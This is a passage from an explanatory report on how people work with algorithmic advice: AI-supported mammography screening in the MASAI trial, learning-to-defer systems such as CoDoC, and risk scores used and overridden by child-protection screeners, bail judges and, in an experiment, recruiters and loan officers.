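The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with those from the follow-up paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026). The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared.

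| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. This follows almost directly from the triage rule. If a tenth of examinations get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

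Screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), without a meaningful increase in false alarms. Radiologists recalled 772 women without cancer in the AI group and 765 in the other group. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous.

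Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive. The researchers tested for non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance. That margin was 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.20 between the two rates.

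The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI-supported reading passed the test. But the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and extends to 18% more interval cancers. The trial therefore did not prove a reduction, although Lund University reported "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

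The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but any additional cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. This is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, for the AI group and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, for the other group.

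If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next round, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Chance affects both numbers, but many of the additional cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Earlier treatment may have helped some of these women and been unnecessary for others. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so the trial cannot confirm the panel's view.

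### What the trial cannot separate

Fewer mammograms had a second reader in the AI group than in the standard group. Radiologists in the AI group also saw a risk score and marks on suspicious areas, and were instructed to recall the women with the highest scores. Removing second readings does not find more cancers, so the gain in detection probably came from one or more of the other changes. Radiologists might also have read more carefully because they had fewer mammograms to read. A hospital that adopts only the triage or only the marks can't assume it will get the same results.

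The trial also had no group in which AI read alone. It shows that radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than AI alone would have. ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study, did examine this. According to AuntMinnie, its researchers compared standard double reading of mammograms from 55,581 women with three alternatives: one radiologist plus AI, two radiologists plus AI, and AI alone. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the AI could not influence their first reading. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus AI did better than standard double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

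MASAI's radiologists all worked at one unit, with mammography machines from one manufacturer and one version of the software. A new version can change what the triage rule does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past screening examinations. The older version gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, and the newer one gave 93.5% that score. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under the same triage rule, the update would have sent more of the screen-detected cancers to a second reader. Another update could send fewer, so a hospital needs to check the rule again whenever the software changes. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

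### Learning when to hand a case to an expert

MASAI's researchers decided in advance that a second radiologist would read any case that scored 10. Learned deferral instead uses records of an expert's past answers to work out which cases a model should decide and which it should hand over. Unlike in MASAI, no human reads the cases the model decides.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe such a system with two functions. The classifier h gives an answer, and the rejector r decides whether to use that answer (r = 0) or ask the expert (r = 1). The system's error rate is

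L(h, r) = E [ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) ]

- x is a case, such as a mammogram, and y is the right answer for it.
- m is the expert's answer.
- 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
- E is the average over all cases.

A case therefore adds to the error rate only if the expert or model that decided it did so incorrectly. To minimise errors, the system should hand a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

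Here are two scans with invented numbers:

| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of "no cancer" | 97% | 60% |
| Model's probability of "cancer" | 3% | 40% |
| Radiologist's chance of being right | 95% | 85% |
| Who should decide | The model | The radiologist |

If half of all scans resemble A and half resemble B, the model alone would be right 78.5% of the time and the radiologist alone 90%. With the rule, the system would be right 91% of the time. This improvement over either alone is called complementarity, and it doesn't require the radiologist to notice any of the model's mistakes. Whether the model or the radiologist is more accurate on a type of scan matters more than the model's own confidence. If the radiologist were right only 55% of the time on scans like B, those scans should stay with the model despite the model's uncertainty.

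A real system has to learn these chances from data. Mozannar and Sontag do this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides 100% among "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer", and training minimises

−log p(y) − 1(m = y) · log p(defer)

The first term shrinks as the network gives a larger share to the right answer. The second shrinks as the share for "defer" grows, but it counts only in examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each share equals the corresponding chance divided by 1 plus the expert's chance of being right. For scan B, "no cancer" gets 0.60 / 1.85, or 32%, and "defer" gets 0.85 / 1.85, or 46%, so the model passes the scan to the expert. For scan A, "no cancer" gets 49.7% and "defer" 48.7%, so the model classifies it.

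Training a classifier and estimating the expert's accuracy together lets a simple classifier concentrate on the cases that the expert finds hard. The alternative is to train the classifier first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. On artificial data designed to test this, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separate approach.

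The basic rule treats all errors as equally bad, which would be dangerous in screening. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is right 99.5% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag's more general formula weights errors differently, so a hospital can count a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm.

### CoDoC

Researchers at Google and DeepMind applied the idea to mammography in a system called CoDoC, which they designed for hospitals that buy an AI system and cannot retrain it (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022; final version 2023). For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the images.

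CoDoC uses these records to estimate how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each confidence score. Because cancers are rare, few cases share any particular score, so it also draws on cases with similar scores. The hospital decides how much weight to give to finding cancers and to avoiding false alarms. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the AI usually decides when its score is very low or very high, and a clinician decides when the score is in between. Anyone can read that rule, even if the AI that produces the scores is opaque.

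The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table shows two settings of CoDoC, both of which send uncertain cases to the usual double reading.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
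| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When set to reduce false alarms, CoDoC did slightly better than double reading on both measures and needed 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. When set to find more cancers, CoDoC gained 3.4 percentage points of sensitivity but lost one point of specificity, which means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The researchers counted the lower specificity as non-inferior because their margin was five points, which is generous for screening.

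In a US dataset with another developer's AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' 96.7% sensitivity and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many human readings. The test included only about 30 women with cancer, so the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain.

All of this evidence comes from historical records. The radiologists had read the mammograms during ordinary work, without an AI selecting which cases they saw. In a clinic using CoDoC, they would see mainly uncertain cases, and they might read these differently than they would in a normal mix. The AI would also decide most women's cases without a radiologist, so any mistakes it made in those cases would go unnoticed unless someone checked a sample. MASAI tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients, and its results are much stronger evidence.

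### What can make deferral fail

Deferral cannot help if the expert is rarely better than the model. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, with five commercial AI systems. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of them. The other two were much better than the radiologists. For these two, the researchers fitted a more flexible deferral rule to the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still brought almost no improvement.

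A deferral rule can also stop working when patients or equipment change. When the researchers applied one of their mammography models to a new US population, the model became less accurate. CoDoC still did better than both the model and the radiologists, but only after learning from 8,783 local examinations, 139 of them with cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, where a distribution shift required adjusting the system's thresholds. A rule that defers every case between two fixed scores will defer the wrong cases if scores shift in this way.

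Experts also differ in accuracy, so a rule based on a radiologist who is right 85% of the time on a scan like B should not hand that scan to a newcomer who is right 55% of the time. CoDoC handled such differences well in England, where it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist whose readings it had not learned from. Other researchers have developed methods that choose among several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews these methods and finds that in many, including those built on Mozannar and Sontag's, training may not find a perfect way to divide the cases even when the available models include one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) continues the work on several experts.

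An expert's accuracy can also change over time, for example if radiologists lose skill because they read fewer mammograms. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem. Online methods update their rule for deferring to experts as new cases arrive, but confirming whether a screening result was correct can take a long time. MASAI's researchers had to wait two years to learn which women with normal results had cancer.

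Hospitals may also have few records that include both the expert's answer and the truth. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, on everyday photographs, the system had a simulated expert's answers for only 5,000 of 55,000 training images. The researchers trained a model to predict the expert's mistakes and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the expert alone. In a clinic, deferral would make the shortage of such records worse, because radiologists would no longer read the cases that the AI keeps. The hospital would then have no new evidence of whether radiologists had become better than the AI at those cases.

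The basic rule also doesn't limit how many cases the expert receives. One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the expert's chance of being right before comparing it with the model's. On scan B, the radiologist's advantage is 25 points. Suppose that on a scan C the radiologist is right 84% of the time and the model 80%. With a penalty of 5 points, the system still hands over B but keeps C. A hospital can raise the penalty until its radiologists can manage the workload. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method, *Probabilistic learning to defer*, that handles both missing expert answers and the distribution of work. The 2026 paper also considers giving the expert advice along with the case, as MASAI did with its marks.

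A system that combines an AI with a human expert can be less fair than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on detecting offensive tweets, and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but rose to 0.45 when a system chose between them by comparing their confidence. A hospital that introduces deferral would need to measure the combined system's errors for each group of patients, even if it had already tested the AI and its radiologists separately.

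### Why the experiment and the trial had different results

Dratsch's experiment measured how radiologists respond to wrong advice, while MASAI measured how well screening worked overall, including the effects of any mistakes the AI made. Both results can be true even if MASAI's radiologists were as easily misled as those in Dratsch's experiment.

Suppose that radiologists find 71% of cancers without AI and 39% of those that the AI misses, as in the eye-tracking study, and that they find 85% of those that the AI marks, which is an invented figure. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, they find 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 39%, or about 80%, which is 9 points more than without AI. If it misses three in ten, they find about 71% and gain nothing. The AI's suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong for 30% of the mammograms after training, because the researchers wanted to study errors. An AI that is wrong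 less often can improve radiologists' average performance while still misleading them when it is wrong.

The form of the advice may matter as well. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a complete answer to the question they had to decide, while those in MASAI saw a risk score and then, for about 30% of examinations, marks that showed them where to look again. The MASAI radiologists were also told to read the images before switching on the marks. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research in which wrong marks did more harm when people saw them at the start than after a first decision. But deciding first did not protect the doctors who classified heartbeats with a failing AI, and MASAI had no group that saw the marks from the start. Its radiologists also saw the risk score before reading the images, so a low score could have made them search less carefully.

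Triage adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone resisting bad advice, since a second radiologist reads the examinations most likely to show cancer. This safeguard is missing when the AI gives a cancer a low score, because only one radiologist then reads the mammogram, after seeing the score. Researchers could investigate these cases by running the AI on the control group's mammograms, which it never analysed during the trial. If radiologists in the control group found more of the low-scoring cancers than those in the AI group did, either the low scores or the missing second reading would explain the difference.

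## Caseworkers and judges who can override a risk score

Child protection workers and bail judges get less feedback on their mistakes than radiologists do, because their decisions change what happens next. When a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, a later diagnosis often reveals the mistake, but a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court if released. In the United States, many of these caseworkers and judges see a risk score and may override it. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many faulty scores, whereas most bail judges in one large city made their decisions worse by overriding.

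### Call screeners in Allegheny County

People who suspect child abuse or neglect can call the county's hotline. A call screener then decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate the family. The screener hears the allegation and can search county records on everyone involved, including earlier reports and criminal history. Those records hold hundreds of pieces of information per case, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into a score:

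1. One model estimates the probability that the authorities will remove a child from home. A second estimates the probability of another report about the child.
2. The tool converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20.
3. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report.
4. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

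This rule makes overrides harder in one direction only, since a screener needs no approval to investigate a family with a low score.

For some time after the launch, a technical fault replaced some of the family's data with zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared screeners' decisions with both versions. The study covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

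Screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score made them mandatory screen-ins, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also followed wrong scores less often than right ones:

| Score on the screen | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in, all cases | 66% |
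| Mandatory screen-in, shown by mistake | 57% |
| 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| 11–15, all other cases | about 30% |

Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. When a score was too high, they investigated less often only if it was near the top of the scale.

The recalculated score is only another prediction, so agreement with it does not prove a screener right. The investigations provide some separate evidence. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 and the correct score was higher, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited. For other families with the same displayed scores, they opened one for 15%.

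De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could still hear the allegation and read the original records, which the fault had not changed. The screeners had also learned to do the job without a score, and those hired later might do worse. Access to the evidence was probably not enough by itself, because the doctors who classified heartbeats with a failing model could hear every recording and still followed much of its bad advice.

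### Racial disparity before and after overrides

Researchers can measure how overrides affect racial disparity by comparing the disparity in the decisions people make with the score to the disparity in the decisions the score alone would produce. They can measure the effect of introducing the score by comparing the disparity in people's decisions with and without it.

A 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, made these comparisons for Allegheny County. County staff objected to its data, in which some children had more than one identity number, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

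| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Screeners kept the tool from widening the disparity. After their decisions, the gap was 10.8 points smaller than it would have been under the score alone, but hardly smaller than before the county had the tool.

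The middle row is hypothetical, because the county never used the score alone to decide which children to investigate. The row assumes an investigation of every child labelled high-risk. That is 58% of all children, more than the screeners investigated. If the county had investigated only the mandatory screen-ins, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The benefit of the overrides therefore depends partly on the cut-off assumed for the score.

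In interviews for the original paper, screeners said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for what the score leaves out. It is unclear whether this made their decisions more accurate. In the original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy. They also doubt the measure, because an investigation can lead to the removal that the tool predicts, and because screeners are not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

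*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that agencies watch some families too closely and make arbitrary decisions about them, and that tools such as Allegheny's absorb these biases. If so, screeners and the score both rely on skewed records, so comparing them cannot reveal the bias. However, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that many agencies expect data to improve decisions, and that Allegheny's project included an ethical analysis before launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. A gap in investigation rates between groups also does not show whether decisions are unfair, since children's needs may differ between those groups. The question of which gap to measure also arose with Amsterdam's welfare fraud model.

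### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether the score made children safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a similar tool did so in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, discussed new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly decided whether the team could see each household's score. The trial included 4,681 children, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

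The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years, mostly from the family's history with child protection. It did not take the new allegation into account, so the team always had information that the model lacked. Workers did not have to look at the score or follow it, though their notes mention it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm by hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, which hospitals record whether or not anyone has investigated the family. With the score available, an index of these visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and admissions with injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5% and 7% of the time, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong. The researchers had chosen the types of visit in advance, but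 not how to combine them into an index. They found no clear effect on removals or new reports.

Teams with the score chose different children to investigate within the same range of scores. They did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. They found injuries on about 11% of the children they investigated, compared with 6% for teams without the score. The children they did not investigate later suffered less harm than those the other teams did not investigate.

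A high score often means that the authorities already know a family well. The county had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. The meeting notes suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history. Teams that had the score discussed custody and recent changes more often. This explanation is plausible, but the notes support it only indirectly.

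The trial is also relevant to Allegheny's mandatory label. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Once teams saw the scores, requiring them to investigate every child who scored 20 would have added little.

The study had no group of families whose cases were decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how that would have turned out, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Even then, the algorithm alone did no better than teams with the score, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

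Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it they investigated both at similar rates. The evidence on Black children is weak, however, because the sample included only about 170, and some of the groups in this comparison had only a few dozen children. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between demographic groups. That result came from a software error, and in the current version the reduction could be due to chance.

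### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail judges decide whether a defendant is jailed or released before trial. Researchers usually evaluate these decisions by whether released defendants miss a court date or get arrested again, which they call misconduct. But they can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which cases have a known outcome.

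Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. An algorithm would also release 80, but not quite the same ones.

| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 70 | 7 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Both detain | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's releases lead to 10 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's releases would lead to 7, plus an unknown number from the ten people only it would release. Its total could be anywhere from 7 to 17, so we can't tell from the data whether the judge or the algorithm decides better.

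The judge may have detained those ten because of something she learned in court that was not in the algorithm's data, so they might be more likely to commit misconduct than the people she released. If they committed misconduct at the same rate as the people she released, one in eight, they would add about one case, for a total of 8, and the algorithm would look better than the judge. If five of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's total would be 12, and her overrides would have prevented two cases.

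The problem also affects child protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues used as evidence the share of families for whom investigators opened a case, but this is known only for families the investigators visited. In their main comparison, De-Arteaga and colleagues avoid the problem by using the corrected score instead of an outcome. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which gave them an outcome for every child.

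### How many judges beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) dealt with selective labels by comparing judges who received similar cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges are assigned almost at random. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

The table above can illustrate the method. The algorithm would release 80 defendants, of whom the judge released 70, with a misconduct rate of 10%. Suppose a more lenient judge with similar cases releases 75 of the equivalent 80, and 12% commit misconduct. The five extra releases came with a rise of two percentage points, so if that trend continues, releasing all 80 should give a rate of about 14%, or 11 cases. The first judge also released 80 people in total, with 10 cases, so her overrides helped slightly.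 The actual study used many judges and many cut-offs. It still had to extrapolate beyond the observed data, though other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

Comparing a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate also separates skill from leniency, so a judge does not look worse simply for preferring to release more people.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The 90% figure also appears in the abstract of the Review of Economic Studies version by Angelova and colleagues.

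The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. They had about as many years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, the researchers trained another algorithm to imitate judges' decisions using only the information available to the first one. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, so the extra information must have helped them. The other judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that the extra information misled them.

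In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. Court records showed that the less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, without reducing misconduct.

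These results apply to one city and depend on the assumption that misconduct is the right standard. Judges there are legally required to consider only misconduct, so the assumption is more reasonable than it would be for child protection.

### Kentucky judges and the same recommendation

Overrides can also widen racial gaps when every defendant with the same score gets the same recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a change in Kentucky, where judges already saw each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright could use them to estimate how decisions would have changed without it.

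For defendants near the cut-off, the recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to set no money bail. Albright puts the increase at 30–40% in another version of the paper. The risk predictions had not changed, so new information about the defendants cannot explain the increase. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature that introduced it if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

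White defendants gained more from the change than Black defendants with identical scores. This was mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. A gap can therefore arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently, as this invented example shows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Judges follow the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
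| County A | 100 | 900 | 80% of the time |
| County B | 500 | 500 | 40% of the time |
| Released without money bail | 280 of 600 (47%) | 920 of 1,400 (66%) | |

Differences within a judge's own decisions may add to this. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that a 2019 version of Albright's work also found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

Albright compares bail decisions, which are known for every defendant, so selective labels do not distort the estimates. But because the estimates are based on decisions rather than outcomes, they cannot show which overrides were mistakes. Researchers can isolate bias more directly with fictitious job or loan applicants, because they then control everything the decision-maker sees.

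### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions use. It uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to release the person without payment or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials saw the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings.

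*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Seeing the score moved officials' decisions modestly towards it. Among people rated 5 for risk of new crime, officials released 45% without payment when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of defendants in the group with the score committed new offences, against 27% in the group without it. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. These comparisons include everyone in each group, whatever the official decided, so they avoid the selective-labels problem.

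Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. The score did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in this county. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even an excellent score could have prevented little misconduct.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the score improved individual decisions, using interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. A judge can err by releasing someone without payment who then commits misconduct, or by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second error can't be observed directly, but randomisation makes it possible to estimate how much the score changes its frequency.

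Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 700 without payment, and 560 of them behave well. With the score, she releases 720, and 575 behave well. Because defendants were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released without payment. With the score, the judge releases 15 more of these people, so 15 fewer have to post bail unnecessarily. The number of released defendants who misbehave rises from 140 to 145, so she makes 10 fewer errors overall.

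In the real data, seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's errors. The judge departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without the score and 25% with it, usually to be more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the errors the score would make alone, as in the example with ten unknown outcomes. Even so, following every recommendation would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail, especially on non-white defendants.

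This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm beat most judges, but they compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations as they stood, with a harsher cut-off than the judge's. A more lenient cut-off might have improved the Dane County score's results, but it could not have improved the score's ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people.

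An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, with no substantial effect on racial differences. Grimon and Mills note that the early research covered only one judge, who saw the score in some cases but not others and may have carried habits over between them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that such carry-over can bias a trial's results. A test of the Dane County data found no carry-over, but may have been too weak to detect it.

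Judges in Utah were much harsher than the same score recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial there with 9,855 cases. Judges required cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score and 46.1% when they did. The judges decided from documents alone, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same documents, including the police account of each arrest. To deal with selective labels, the researchers assumed that, among cases with similar documents, the decision did not depend on anything else that predicts misconduct. This assumption is more believable than usual because the judges had little other information.

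Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score leaves out the effect of bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest if released without payment. Bail would lower the risk to 10% for one and leave it at 40% for the other. Their scores are the same, but a judge has a reason to require bail only for the first. A judge who overrides the score for this reason can be right even if the score is accurate. In the Utah data, whether judges did better with the score depended on how much weight the researchers gave to the harm of bail. The more weight they gave it, the better the decisions made with the score looked, because the score made judges more lenient.

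Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that risk-scoring tools have changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most.

### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

Overrides helped most where officials knew something relevant that the model did not. Allegheny's screeners had information from the call and the correct records, and Colorado's teams had the new allegation. But all the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also knew things that the algorithm did not, and most of them used that knowledge badly. Colorado's workers knew what their score included and left out, which may have helped them see where their own judgement was needed. Having to persuade their colleagues may also have helped, but the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

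Feedback may explain why experience did not help the judges more. A judge hears when a defendant she released commits a crime, but she does not find out whether one she detained would have come back to court. Experience can therefore make her more cautious without making her better at deciding whom to release. Judges' overreaction to another defendant's violent crime is consistent with this explanation. A court that assigns cases randomly could provide the missing feedback by estimating, as Angelova and colleagues did, how each judge's overrides compare with the algorithm at her own release rate. They suggest teaching the less successful judges to focus on what the best ones consider, and restricting their discretion if that fails. Banning all overrides would have reduced misconduct in the city they studied, but it would also have stopped the 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm.

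Incentives can push overrides in one direction regardless of the evidence. The public notices a violent crime by a released defendant far more than a needless detention, so judges have more to fear from releasing someone than from detaining them. Kentucky's recommendation made judges less afraid to release some defendants, and Allegheny's approval rule makes it harder for screeners to leave a family with a high score alone. Neither measure separates well-founded overrides from careless ones. A supervisor could do so by asking screeners what information they have that the model lacks, both when they want to leave a high-scoring family alone and when they want to investigate a low-scoring one.

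## Recruiters and loan officers advised by a discriminatory model

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Experiments can show more directly than court or child protection records whether the model or the person caused an unequal outcome. In one experiment, recruiters and bankers mostly ignored a discriminatory model and followed their own preferences. In another, people without strong preferences largely reproduced a model's racial bias.

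### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The experiment began with 528 members of the public, who acted as applicants. For the hiring task, each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending task, each decided how much they would repay if they were lent 100 points that grew to 300. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. Choosing someone for their gender or nationality could therefore cost them money.

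The researchers used the applicants' results to train two models for each task. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Both generic models learned to favour men strongly over women and Germans somewhat over Italians, although nobody had written a rule to do so. The fair models were about 85% accurate, compared with 92% for the generic ones. The researchers had first tried to keep both characteristics and correct for bias by reweighting the training examples, but they couldn't protect gender and nationality at the same time.

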